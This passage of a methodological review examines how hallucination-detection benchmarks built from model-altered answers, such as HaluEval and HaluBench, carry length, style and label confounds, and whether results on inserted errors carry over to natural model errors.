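| 1–10 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
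| 11–20 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 21–30 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 800 | 500 |

A classifier given only the bin has an AUROC of 0.76 before matching and exactly 0.5 after. Answer lengths may still differ within a bin, for instance if most of the altered answers in the middle row have 19 words and most of the faithful ones have 12. Narrower bins reduce this problem, but the builder must then discard more answers.

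In October 2026, Ansari and Agrahari used this method in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* They had four open models answer questions from two datasets using retrieved passages. To produce the altered answers, they prompted the model to make one local change while keeping the short style. The model could change a name, date or number, combine two retrieved facts into an unsupported relation, or add a plausible detail. They kept an altered answer only if an LLM judge called it unsupported, and then matched the two classes by word count.

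After matching, length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530 in the eight combinations of model and dataset. The matched sets ranged from 746 to 2,208 answers, and the faithful answers averaged about 26 to 31 words. Ansari and Agrahari give only the figures after matching, so it isn't clear how strong a length cue the matching removed.

Selecting answers leaves their text intact, but it can change the mix of errors. An added detail usually makes an answer longer, while replacing one number with another doesn't. If the faithful answers are short, matching by length will discard more additions than replacements, so the final set will contain fewer unsupported claims than the builder intended. A builder should therefore count the error types again after matching.

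Matching by length also leaves every other cue in place. In the matched data, perplexity still separated the two classes with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.91. Ansari and Agrahari take this as evidence that unsupported claims are less predictable from the retrieved text, which is plausible. But the same model seems to have both written and scored each answer. It wrote the faithful answers from an ordinary prompt, so it probably assigns them a high probability under that prompt. It wrote the altered ones under different instructions, which could make them less probable under the ordinary prompt even if they were true. On natural errors, perplexity had a mean AUROC of only 0.584, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

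### One answer or two?

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, May 2026) makes the strongest published claim about artefacts in HaluEval. It tests 22 detection methods on six datasets and introduces a control, TxtEmb, that uses only the text of the answers. TxtEmb has an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The paper concludes that a detector with a similar score on HaluEval is picking up differences in surface text rather than hallucination.

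TxtEmb represents each answer as a list of word weights, with higher weights for words that are rare in the collection (a scheme known as TF-IDF). It then calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists:

*s* = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

The score is 1 if the two answers have the same relative word weights and 0 if they have no words in common. One of the two is the correct answer, which a detector in ordinary use doesn't have.

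The formula also can't show which of the two answers is wrong, because it gives one number for the pair and that number stays the same if the answers are swapped. An AUROC requires a score for each answer. Those scores could come from comparing each answer with the reference. The correct answer would then match itself perfectly, and almost any answer with different words would score lower. That would explain the 0.98 on HaluEval, but it should give nearly the same result on every dataset of this kind, and TxtEmb scores only 0.71 on MedHallu. Without knowing how each answer was scored, it is hard to say what the 0.98 measures.

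Hussain and Kantarcioglu justify comparing the two answers by stating that HaluEval presents both in the same prompt, and a diagram in their paper shows them marked "Correct" and "Hallucination". But Li and colleagues, who built HaluEval, showed models one answer per question, choosing the right or the altered one at random, and asked whether it contained a hallucination. ChatGPT judged 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly this way. It saw both answers together only in a separate test, where it did no better than guessing, so it didn't benefit from whatever the second answer revealed.

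Other researchers have also kept the two answers apart. In *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform, each HaluEval prompt contains either factual or hallucinated content. *CHORD* (2026), a study of hallucination detection across models, has a model write its own answer and never shows it the altered one. The confusion may come from HaluEval's format, which *CHORD* describes as storing the right and altered answers side by side in each record. A researcher who pastes the whole record into a prompt will create the problem that *PARALLAX* describes, but the prompt causes it, not HaluEval itself.

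A cue can be perfect for pairs and almost useless for single answers. Suppose right answers are equally likely to have any length from 1 to 20 words, and every altered answer is exactly two words longer than its right answer. Anyone who sees both can always identify the altered answer by picking the longer one. Someone who sees only a 12-word answer can't tell whether it is right or an altered version of a 10-word right answer. Length alone gives an AUROC of only 0.60 for single answers. HaluEval's prompt sets the length of the altered answer relative to the right one, so altered answers are likely to be easier to recognise in pairs than alone.

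Similar scores are weak evidence that a detector relies on the same cues as the control, even when the control is sound. *PARALLAX* marks a detector as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the TxtEmb score. But two methods can score similarly for different reasons, and a detector that checked every fact perfectly would score 1.00 on HaluEval and still be marked as suspect. To show that a detector relies on a cue, researchers have to remove the cue and test the detector again.

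Hussain and Kantarcioglu did something close to this with DRIFT, a detector they trained on the internal states of a language model. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's answers and 0.62 when a model answered the questions freely. They attribute the drop to the artefact. However, the new answers contained natural errors instead of inserted ones and needed new labels, and either change could have made the task harder. The size of the drop is also uncertain because the paper elsewhere lists DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval as 0.91 and as 0.64.

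### The same answers under another name

*PARALLAX* treats HaluBench as one of two clean datasets, in which a model answers freely and receives a label afterwards. DRIFT has an AUROC of 0.91 on it, which the paper presents as evidence of real detection ability. But Ravi and colleagues, who built HaluBench, describe a very different origin:

| Part of HaluBench | Number of answers | Origin of the hallucinations |
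|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 10,000 | ChatGPT altered right answers |
| Four sets of reading, financial and medical questions | 4,000 | GPT-4o altered right answers |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Models made natural errors |

For the four sets in the middle row, GPT-4o received the question, the right answer and the evidence, with a prompt asking how to change the answer "subtly such that it would be wrong". RAGTruth contains ordinary model responses in which people marked the hallucinated words. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth responses in HaluBench contain a hallucination. If about half of the HaluEval answers are altered ones, natural errors make up roughly 2% of the hallucinations in HaluBench.

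*PARALLAX* rejects HaluEval as contaminated but accepts HaluBench, about two thirds of which is HaluEval. Its test used a balanced sample of 500 HaluBench answers. If the sample reflected the whole benchmark, about 330 of them came from HaluEval.

The paper's own control supports the same conclusion. A diagram gives TxtEmb an AUROC of about 0.50 on the clean datasets, which would mean that the surface text gives no clue to the label. But the results table lists 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth, the other clean dataset. The HaluBench figure is higher than those for MedHallu (0.71) and TruthfulQA (0.69), which *PARALLAX* classes as affected by the artefact.

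HaluEval may still contain surface cues, and the 13-word answer about Albany is a good reason to suspect that it does. But *PARALLAX* doesn't measure how well a detector could do from a single altered answer, and its contrast between contaminated and clean datasets no longer holds once HaluBench is moved to the other group.

HaluBench also illustrates that label quality and artefacts are separate problems. Human annotators checked 200 examples from the four sets that GPT-4o had altered, with an average agreement of 0.94. Even when the labels are accurate, a detector can still guess them without checking the facts, as the "3.7%" in the PepsiCo example suggests.

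### What a picture of the answers can prove

Chen and colleagues, who created the TRIVIA+ benchmark, used plots to show how inserted errors differ from natural ones. They used a language model trained to compare texts to turn each example into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. They then plotted the examples as points on a plane, with hallucinations in red and correct answers in green. The red and green points are separate for HaluEval, which contains inserted errors, but mixed for RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, which contain natural ones.

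Chen and colleagues drew the plots with UMAP, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to two coordinates while keeping similar examples close together where possible. UMAP normally doesn't use labels, but they used a supervised version, which also favours placing examples with the same label together. This version can neatly separate the examples it was fitted on by label, even when the labels have little to do with the text.

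They avoided this problem by fitting UMAP on the training examples and plotting the test examples. The red and green test points in HaluEval can separate only if something in the embeddings predicts the label of new examples. The plot is therefore evidence that HaluEval's altered answers are easy to recognise, which is consistent with the near-perfect score of the team's fine-tuned detector.

The plot isn't evidence that altered answers can be recognised without the facts, because it would look the same under several explanations. The caption doesn't specify whether the embeddings represent the answer alone or the answer with its source. If the source was included, the embeddings may reflect real contradictions between the two, which a detector is supposed to find. If only the answer was included, the separation could come from length, wording or the language model's general knowledge.

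The mixed colours in the other two plots are also hard to interpret. Two coordinates can't preserve everything in an embedding, so classes that overlap in a plot may be separable in the full embedding. The datasets also differ in size and in their share of hallucinations. UMAP had far more labelled examples to learn from in HaluEval (20,000) than in TRIVIA+ (3,224) or the part of RAGTruth that the team used (989). Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinations, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+ and 29% in RAGTruth.

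Chen and colleagues could separate these explanations by training their detector once on complete examples and once on answers alone, using equally large, balanced samples from all three datasets. If the answer-only detector stayed near 99% on HaluEval, the source would be almost irrelevant to the score. If it fell to about 50%, the detector would have needed the question or the source to recognise the errors.

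## Do detectors learn the error or the style of the model that wrote it?

In HaluEval, people wrote most of the correct answers and ChatGPT wrote all of the altered ones. "Contains an error" and "comes from a model" therefore describe nearly the same answers, and a detector can score well by learning to recognize either property. Because of this confound, a high score doesn't show which one the detector learned. Matching correct and altered answers by length removes one sign of who wrote them but leaves others, such as vocabulary and punctuation.

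To separate the two properties, a test set needs four kinds of answer. In the library example, they might be:

| | No error | Error |
|---|---|---|
| **Not rewritten by a model** | Seed answer: "Loans of children's books rose by 40%." | A person's error: "Loans of children's books rose by 14%." |
| **Rewritten by a model** | Neutral rewrite: "Children's book loans saw a 40% increase." | Altered answer: "Children's book loans saw a 14% increase." |

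A neutral rewrite is a correct answer that the synthesis model has reworded without changing its meaning. The usual dataset contains only seed answers and altered answers, so it covers just two of the four combinations of correctness (correct or incorrect) and writer (the synthesis model or another source).

Suppose a detector can't check facts but recognizes the synthesis model's writing perfectly and flags all of it. On the usual dataset, its accuracy is 100%. On the four-cell test, it still classifies the seed answers and altered answers correctly, but it wrongly flags every neutral rewrite and misses every error written by a person. If the four cells are the same size, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A detector that checks facts perfectly would score 100% on both, so only the four-cell test distinguishes the two detectors.

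### What happened when ChatGPT rewrote true articles

The clearest experiments with neutral rewrites come from fake news research, where the same confound appeared earlier. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019), for example, treated identifying who wrote a text and judging whether it is true as separate tasks.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, started with true and fake articles written by people. They had ChatGPT write more fake articles, each from the headline and short description of a human-written one. They trained ten detectors on the human-written true articles and equal numbers of human-written and ChatGPT-written fakes, then tested the detectors on true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

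The detector based on RoBERTa-large, a small language model, flagged these shares of the articles in the larger dataset as fake:

| Writer | True articles flagged | Fake articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 78% |
| ChatGPT | 76% | 99.9% |

The detector flagged true articles in ChatGPT's wording about as often as fake articles written by people. Its accuracy would be 90% on equal numbers of human-written true articles and ChatGPT-written fakes, the two combinations that hallucination datasets usually include. It would be 71% if the test also included true articles in ChatGPT's wording and human-written fakes, with all four types in equal numbers.

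The other nine detectors had the same weakness to different degrees. Across all ten, accuracy on the paraphrased true articles ranged from 24% to 58%. Adding such paraphrases to the training data raised it to between 89% and 95%. Accuracy on human-written fakes also rose, by 6 to 13 percentage points, perhaps because the detectors could no longer rely on authorship. However, the comparison leaves out human-written true articles and ChatGPT-written fakes, so accuracy on those may have fallen.

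The original training data included human-written fakes, which hallucination datasets usually lack. These didn't prevent the bias, because every ChatGPT article in the training data was fake.

Some paraphrases may have introduced errors. The researchers filtered them by hand and measured an average similarity to the originals of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, but a paraphrase with one wrong name could still score that high. Errors probably don't explain why the detector flagged three quarters of the paraphrases, though, because it had no source to check them against. This also limits the comparison with hallucination detection, since a detector that can check an answer against its source has less need of stylistic clues, so its bias may be smaller.

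### Style, truth or the prompt?

Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, describe how the results of a pure authorship detector would look. Such a detector flags machine-written articles at the same rate whether they are true or fake, so its accuracies on the two kinds should add up to 100%:

accuracy on machine-written true articles ≈ 1 − accuracy on machine-written fake articles

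The right-hand side is 0.1% for the RoBERTa-large detector, but the detector's accuracy on ChatGPT's true articles was 24%, so it had learned some difference between ChatGPT's true and fake articles. Su, Cardie and Nakov found the same pattern in their own detectors and concluded that these had learned some features related to truth.

The difference may instead have come from the prompts. ChatGPT made up the fake articles from a headline and a description but paraphrased the true ones from existing articles, and the two tasks could leave different traces in the text. Such traces mattered in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written Russian text, where the source of a text separated the classes better than its style did and changing only the formatting could reverse a verdict. Neutral rewrites should therefore come from a prompt as close as possible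 to the one that inserts the errors.

Detectors can also learn to associate a model's style with true articles. Su, Cardie and Nakov trained some detectors on data in which half of the true articles were ChatGPT paraphrases and all the fakes were written by people. A detector based on RoBERTa-large caught 80% of the human-written fakes but only 20% of ChatGPT's. When all the true training articles were ChatGPT's, it caught only 4% of ChatGPT's fakes. That figure rose to 98% when ChatGPT had written a third of the training fakes.

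The direction of the bias thus depends on which class the model's writing appeared in during training. This may help explain why the detectors in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) were generally worse at identifying fake news after a language model had paraphrased it, although the results varied by dataset and detector type.

Another way to avoid the confound is to train only on human-written text. Detectors that Su, Cardie and Nakov trained this way classified ChatGPT's articles almost as accurately as human-written ones. But they were less robust on a second collection of news, where the RoBERTa detector's accuracy on human-written true articles fell by 52 percentage points. The drop was 44 points when the training data had equal numbers of all four kinds of article. The researchers recommend including some machine-written text in both classes if the detector will be used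 on new kinds of news.

### Filling the empty cells

A few datasets for judging summaries and answers fill one of the missing cells, though not all were built for this purpose. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) introduced SummEdits, a benchmark of edited summaries from ten domains, including law, sales and academic writing. Its builders checked a small set of seed summaries by hand, generated many edited versions and had people label each version as consistent or inconsistent with the source.

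Here, a failed edit does no harm because it produces a correct example that has been through the same editing process as the errors. Labelling the edits takes more work than assuming the prompt produced the intended error, but the builders found that annotators could judge edits fairly easily and agreed well with each other.

*SummExecEdit* (2024) shows how the confound can return when a dataset combines sources. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote its 2,121 inconsistent summaries, while its 2,120 consistent ones came from SummEdits. Every summary had been edited, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognizing edited text, but it could learn which project an edit came from. *SummExecEdit* also removed new edits that changed dates or numbers or swapped opposites, which could make the two sources easier to tell apart.

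Filling the other empty cell requires errors written by people. For a benchmark of questions about images, *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) has people write hallucinated answers from scratch, without using a language model, to compare how well detectors handle human-written and model-written errors. The writers must imitate the style of language models. This makes the comparison fairer but weakens it as a test of style, because a detector that relies on style may flag these answers too if the imitation is good.

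### Does matching the style help?

Xie and colleagues tried to prevent the confound by giving the synthesis model a list of the correct responses' stylistic features. They then measured the distance between the sets of altered and correct responses by averaging three measures, two that compare embeddings and one that compares patterns of word frequency.

| Dataset | HaluEval's method | Own method without the style list | Own method with the style list |
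|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDialKG | 0.362 | 0.291 | 0.256 |
| ReDial | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.201 |
| SalesBot | 0.418 | 0.427 | 0.398 |

The style list reduced the distance by 12.0%, 11.5% and 6.8%, so most of it remained. It is unclear how much of the remaining distance matters, because Xie and colleagues don't give the distance between two random samples of correct responses. That baseline wouldn't be zero, and it would show how low the other distances could reasonably go.

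The measures also mix style with content. A response about multiplication in a conversation about music will have an embedding far from those of the other responses, even if it closely imitates their style. Some of the distance therefore comes from the errors the researchers meant to insert.

The confound doesn't require human authors, because two sets of machine-generated responses can differ as much as human and machine writing if different systems or prompts produced them. SalesBot's correct responses were generated automatically, yet they were the furthest from the altered ones, and detectors scored highest on this dataset, with an average F1 of 0.963.

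Style matching made the altered responses only slightly harder to detect. Averaged over detectors trained on three kinds of data, F1 was 0.917 on test responses made without the style list and 0.908 on those made with it. Either the list left most of the stylistic clues in place or the detectors didn't depend much on the clues it removed. F1 is also an insensitive measure here, because three quarters of the responses were altered and a detector that flagged every response would score 0.857.

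The evidence also conflicts on whether style matching helps detectors with new tasks. In the main results, detectors trained with style matching had an average F1 of 0.867 on datasets they hadn't trained on, compared with 0.824 for those trained without it. But the detailed results in the appendix average about 0.889 without style matching, which would reverse the conclusion.

### Changing the synthesis model

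If a detector has learned one model's style, its score should fall when another model writes the altered answers. Xie and colleagues tested this with six synthesis models. Their detectors averaged an F1 of 0.938 on altered responses from the model that wrote their training data, and 0.846 on responses from the other five. Flagging every response would score slightly higher than that, at 0.857, although a detector that raises few false alarms but misses some errors could also score 0.846.

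The results behind these averages vary widely. On OpenDialKG, the detector trained on Llama 2 13B's responses dropped from 0.977 to 0.651 when tested on other models' responses. On ReDial, the one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's responses rose from 0.834 to 0.907. The Llama detector's score could have dropped because it learned Llama's style, or because the smaller model inserted obvious errors and the detector never trained on subtle ones. The Claude detector may have improved because the other models' errors were easier to detect. A cross-model test changes both the style and the difficulty of the errors, so these score changes can't show the effect of style alone.

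Xie and colleagues also trained detectors on data from several synthesis models, keeping the total amount of data the same. They report that average F1 on test data from the same models fell from 0.938 to 0.912, although the averages in their results table give 0.924. They take this drop as a sign that the models' responses differ considerably, even within one model family.

Training on responses from several models instead of one raised F1 from 0.846 to 0.878 on models that hadn't contributed to the training data, as would be expected if variety makes it harder for a detector to rely on any one model's style. Style matching had no such benefit. Detectors trained on one model's responses scored 0.867 without the style list and 0.846 with it, though the test responses for the detectors trained without it may have been easier.

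Lin and colleagues found much smaller changes with HalluPeer. They trained a detector on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B, then tested it on new sets in which two other models had inserted errors using the same instructions. With Mistral-Small-3.1, F1 fell by 0.005 to 0.020, depending on the conference and on whether the detector judged sentences or whole reviews. With Llama-3.3-70B, it rose by 0.001 to 0.019. Lin and colleagues conclude that the detector recognizes inconsistencies in meaning and doesn't merely exploit "stylistic tics".

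The results are good evidence that the detectors don't rely on habits that only Qwen has. They can't rule out that the detectors rely on habits Qwen, Mistral and Llama share, because people wrote the unaltered reviews. Reviewers often write in a hurry, with abbreviations and small grammatical errors, and any of the three models may tidy these up when it changes a detail in a sentence.

Suppose that 90% of the edited sentences from each model have this tidier style, compared with 10% of the untouched ones. A detector that looked only for the style would score the same on all three models, with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, even though it used no information about the papers under review. Giving every model the same instructions makes shared habits more likely, since a prompt that asks for an exaggerated claim may produce similar phrases from each of them.

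The HalluPeer detector also flagged all 20 errors that experts found in authentic reviews, which the synthesis models hadn't edited, so it can't be relying only on those models' style. It is still unknown how much of its score on inserted errors depends on style.

The edits that Lin and colleagues discarded as equivalent to the original could provide a better test, because they are close to neutral rewrites and come from the same model and prompt as the inserted errors. People would need to confirm that the meaning hadn't changed. If the detector then flagged these sentences much more often than untouched ones, it would be reacting to the editing.

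### Rewriting both classes

In Zhang and colleagues' training data, both the faithful responses and the hallucinations were GPT-4 rewrites, so rewriting alone would not reveal the label. Without the faithful rewrites, overall F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.683, with drops from 0.812 to 0.747 for faithful responses and from 0.713 to 0.618 for hallucinations.

We should see this result if the detector had begun to rely on signs of rewriting. But switching to the chatbot's original responses also put more hallucinations into the "correct" class, which could have lowered the score even if the style had stayed the same.

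GPT-4 wrote the original responses, as the chatbot, and both kinds of rewrite, so the experiment also doesn't compare human writing with a model's. Any difference in style was between GPT-4 answering a user and GPT-4 revising an answer, and was probably smaller than the difference in HaluEval.

A cleaner version would use only responses that were faithful both before and after rewriting. The team found 40 of these in a hand check of 100 responses, so the 2,000 chatbot responses that Zhang and colleagues generated should contain about 800. One detector could train on the original wording of these 800 and another on the rewritten wording, and both could use the same hallucinations. Their correct classes would then have equally good labels and differ only in wording.

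Another of their results is more informative about authorship. They trained the same small model on HaluEval's conversation data and tested it on their human-labelled responses, all written by GPT-4. Since every test response had the same author, recognizing machine writing couldn't help. A detector whose verdicts were unrelated to the truth would be expected to have an average F1 across the two classes of at most 0.5. The one trained on HaluEval had 0.702.

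The detector had therefore learned something from the confounded data besides who wrote a response. That could be an ability to check facts, but it could also include a preference for short responses, since longer ones tend to contain more errors in natural data too. Because the test set has a single author, the result can't show whether the detector would also flag correct responses just because a model had reworded them.

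### Agreeing with wrong labels

The labels themselves provide one more test, which doesn't require any new answers. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong and that a detector disagrees with only 1% of the labels. Even if every disagreement falls on a wrong label, the detector has reproduced the other wrong labels, which make up 4% of the set. A detector that judged only by the facts would have disagreed with them. In general, if a share *n* of the labels is wrong and the detector disagrees with a share *d*, then:

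share of wrong labels that the detector reproduces ≥ *n* − *d*

The test is informative only if *n* is larger than *d*. It also works for each class separately.

The fine-tuned detector of Chen and colleagues, with its 99.6% accuracy on HaluEval's questions, had a recall of 0.993, so it disagreed with the label on 0.7% of the altered answers. What this implies depends on how many of ChatGPT's edits failed:

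| Altered answers that are still correct | Correct answers flagged, as a share of all altered answers | As a share of the failed edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No minimum | No minimum |
| 1% | At least 0.3% | At least 30% |
| 2% | At least 1.3% | At least 65% |
| 5% | At least 4.3% | At least 86% |

Nobody has published a failure rate for these edits. The 5% in the last row is only an illustration, taken from the rate Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-4's hallucinated rewrites of chatbot responses. HaluEval's rate might be higher, because it used an older model and a selection step that could favour failed edits, or lower, because short answers to factual questions may be easier to falsify. If the rate is 0.7% or less, the detector's agreement with the labels is not suspicious.

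The seed answers allow a stricter test. The detector's precision of 0.999 means it flagged only about 0.1% of them. If 1% of the seed answers were wrong, it would have missed at least nine in ten of the wrong ones.

Reproducing wrong labels proves that a detector uses something other than the facts, but not necessarily the synthesis model's style. If many failed edits are vague but true, like "a highway in Kentucky", the detector may have learned that vague answers are usually labeled "hallucination". It would then be relying on the answers' content, whoever wrote them.

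People could distinguish these explanations by reading a sample of the altered answers. If 5% of the alterations failed to introduce an error, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 answers that were still correct. After the reader set aside the vague ones, the rest would be neutral rewrites that the synthesis model had produced by accident. If the detector flagged most of these but passed nearly all the seed answers, it would most likely be reacting to the model's wording.

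## Do results on inserted errors hold for errors models make unprompted?

A detector's score on altered answers is useful mainly for predicting how well it will catch natural errors. Training a detector on altered answers is useful only if it then catches natural errors too.

### The same methods on three datasets

Chen and colleagues tried several detection methods on HaluEval, whose errors ChatGPT inserted, and on two datasets of natural errors, RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+. These are the F1 scores for an LLM judge running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned:

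| Detector | HaluEval (inserted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |

Both detectors do much worse on natural errors, and Chen and colleagues conclude that inserted errors are easier to detect. But they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset, so no detector in the table was trained on inserted errors and then tested on natural ones. The fine-tuned scores measure how well a model can learn to separate the two classes within one dataset. They leave training on one dataset and testing on another to future work.

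F1 also falls with the base rate, which differs between the datasets. The published precision (*P*), recall (*R*) and accuracy (*A*) are enough to work it out. Let *b* be the base rate. The detector misses a share (1 − *R*)*b* of all answers. It correctly flags a share *Rb*, and for each correct flag it raises 1/*P* − 1 false alarms. These are all its mistakes, so:

1 − *A* = *b*[(1 − *R*) + *R*(1/*P* − 1)]

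For the judge on RAGTruth, *P* is 0.482, *R* is 0.856 and *A* is 0.806. The left side is 0.194 and the bracket is 0.144 + 0.920 = 1.064, which gives a base rate of 18.2%. The fine-tuned model's figures give 18.3%. Chen and colleagues list 29.1% for RAGTruth as a whole, so hallucinations must be less common in the test portion than in the rest. The same calculation gives 50% for HaluEval and 35% for TRIVIA+.

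The false alarm rate follows from the same figures:

false alarm rate = *Rb*(1/*P* − 1) / (1 − *b*)

For the judge on RAGTruth, this is 0.168 / 0.818, or about 21%. Here are the results for both detectors:

| Detector | HaluEval: recall / false alarm rate | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.87 / 0.24 | 0.86 / 0.21 | 0.82 / 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.99 / 0.001 | 0.70 / 0.09 | 0.77 / 0.30 |

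The judge did about as well on RAGTruth's natural errors as on HaluEval's inserted ones. Its F1 fell from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth because hallucinations were rarer in RAGTruth. If only 18.2% of HaluEval's answers had been altered, the same recall and false alarm rate would have given an F1 of 0.59, slightly below the RAGTruth score. The judge's published AUROC was also similar on both datasets, at 0.815 on HaluEval and 0.825 on RAGTruth. For a detector that only answers yes or no, AUROC is the average of recall and one minus the false alarm rate.

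The judge did somewhat worse on TRIVIA+, with an AUROC of 0.766. The errors in TRIVIA+ are natural, but its questions aren't a random sample. Chen and colleagues kept questions where one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, because they expected more hallucinations on those questions.

The fine-tuned model's drop to an F1 of 0.671 is too large to be explained by any plausible base rate of hallucinations. With a recall of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.001, its F1 would still be about 0.99 if only one answer in twenty contained a hallucination.

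### Why the fine-tuned model did worse

Inserted errors may be easier to learn because of artefacts or the synthesis model's style, but the datasets also differ in other ways. HaluEval has about six times as many examples as TRIVIA+, so it gave the fine-tuned model far more training data. This could explain why that model's results changed so much while those of the judge, which wasn't trained on these datasets, hardly changed.

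TRIVIA+ also has longer sources, with a median of about 2,800 characters compared with 321 in HaluEval, and a few approach 94,000. The fine-tuned model's F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.504 for answers with sources over 5,000 characters and 0.725 for those with sources under 1,000, which is still far below 0.996. Source length therefore explains some of the gap but can't explain most of it.

Label errors may also affect scores differently on TRIVIA+ and HaluEval. TRIVIA+ annotators often disagreed, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.46, and any wrong labels that remain would lower even a perfect detector's score. On HaluEval, a detector may score higher by making the same errors as the labels.

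A fair comparison would train a separate copy of the model on each dataset, using equal numbers of examples and sources of similar length, and test every copy on every dataset. If the copy trained on HaluEval did badly on RAGTruth while the one trained on TRIVIA+ did well, the inserted errors would be the likely cause.

### Does the best detector stay the best?

Someone choosing between detectors may not care about the exact scores as long as the better detector comes out ahead. Chen and colleagues also tested SelfCheckGPT, a method that collects several answers to the same question and flags an answer that is inconsistent with them. They used three fresh answers from either GPT-4-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their comparison included a third dataset of natural errors, Dolly, with answers from seven older models. The AUROC values were:

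| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.708 | 0.729 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| LLM judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.692 | 0.766 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.999 | 0.871 | – | 0.777 |

SelfCheckGPT beats the judge by about 0.09 on HaluEval but loses to it by 0.24 on RAGTruth, where it is only a little better than guessing. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, the version with GPT-4-mini flagged 94% of RAGTruth's hallucinations but also about 77% of its correct answers.

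They don't explain the reversal. One possible reason is answer length. If the right answer is a single name and the altered answer gives another, comparing it with three fresh answers will usually reveal the error. A longer answer to a web search question contains many true details that three fresh answers may leave out, and the method could wrongly count those omissions as inconsistencies.

The ranking also differs among the natural datasets. By this measure, SelfCheckGPT with Claude beats the judge on Dolly and TRIVIA+, as it does on HaluEval, but the judge wins on RAGTruth. The measure slightly favours SelfCheckGPT, which gives a score that works at many thresholds, while the judge gives only a verdict. By F1, the judge is ahead on TRIVIA+, at 0.694 to 0.675. The change in ranking between HaluEval and RAGTruth therefore can't be attributed to inserted errors alone, since moving from one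 set of natural errors to another can change the ranking as much.

### A closer comparison, from translation

A cleaner test would keep the model, task and labelling the same and change only how the errors arose. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with machine translation. It defines a hallucination as translated content unrelated to the original sentence, and an omission as content that the translation leaves out.

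They used the translation model NLLB-200 for 18 translation directions, such as English to Yoruba. For the natural set, the model translated normally. For the artificial set, they multiplied the output of the layers that connect the translation to the original sentence by 0.3, so that the model made less use of the original. Professional translators labelled both sets by the same rules. The artificial errors differ from altered answers because they weren't made by changing a correct translation. But the comparison doesn't rely on automatic labels, which complicate most other comparisons.

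The detectors were existing methods that had not been trained on either set. The table gives results for five of the eight detectors, on subsets with equal numbers of each kind of error from each text source and translation direction. The score works like AUROC and is higher when a detector ranks more severe errors above less severe ones.

| What the method measures | Hallucinations: natural / artificial | Omissions: natural / artificial |
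|---|---|---|
| How probable the translation is, according to the model | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.59 |
| How much the translated words depend on the original | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.47 / 0.51 |
| How much of the original the model used | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.76 / 0.61 |
| Similarity in meaning, by a separate model (LaBSE) | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.60 |
| Whether each text entails the other, by a separate model | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.67 |

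The method in the second row benefits most from the change in ranking between natural and artificial errors. It looks for translations that depend too little on the original, and the researchers made the artificial errors by weakening that dependence. It did worse than the simple probability of the translation on natural hallucinations but better on artificial ones. For omissions, the best method on natural errors came third on artificial ones, and the entailment method rose from fifth to first.

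In Dale and colleagues' matched subsets for hallucinations, the top three methods changed order, but the other five kept their places. A test on artificial errors could have ruled out the weak methods, though it would have been a poor way to choose between the strong ones. These results are less discouraging than their warning that conclusions from artificial errors probably won't carry over.

The result matters most for detectors that use a model's internal signals. If one model writes an altered answer and a second model reads it, the second model's signals reflect how it processes an error it didn't generate. Those signals may be different when the second model generates an error itself.

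### From GPT-4's edits to a chatbot's own errors

For training, the direct test is to train a detector on inserted errors and then try it on natural ones. Zhang and colleagues trained their small classifier on GPT-4's rewrites of chatbot responses and tested it on 312 of the chatbot's ordinary responses, which paid annotators had labelled. The F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, were:

| Detector | F1 |
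|---|---|
| Trained on GPT-4's rewrites of chatbot responses | 0.762 |
| Trained on HaluEval | 0.702 |
| SCALE, a model trained on other data to check entailment | 0.687 |
| Trained on FADE, a dataset of human responses with altered facts | 0.625 |
| G-Eval, an LLM judge using GPT-4 | 0.608 |
| SelfCheckGPT, better of two versions | 0.579 |

The small classifier had therefore learned something useful about natural errors, and it outperformed a far larger model used without training. With 312 responses, its lead of 0.154 over G-Eval is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but its lead of 0.060 over the HaluEval version is less certain.

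However, the comparison is old. GPT-4 was a leading model in 2023, and a current judge would probably do much better. The test was also easier than ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues put the responses with the most confident labels in the test set and kept the other 90 responses for development.

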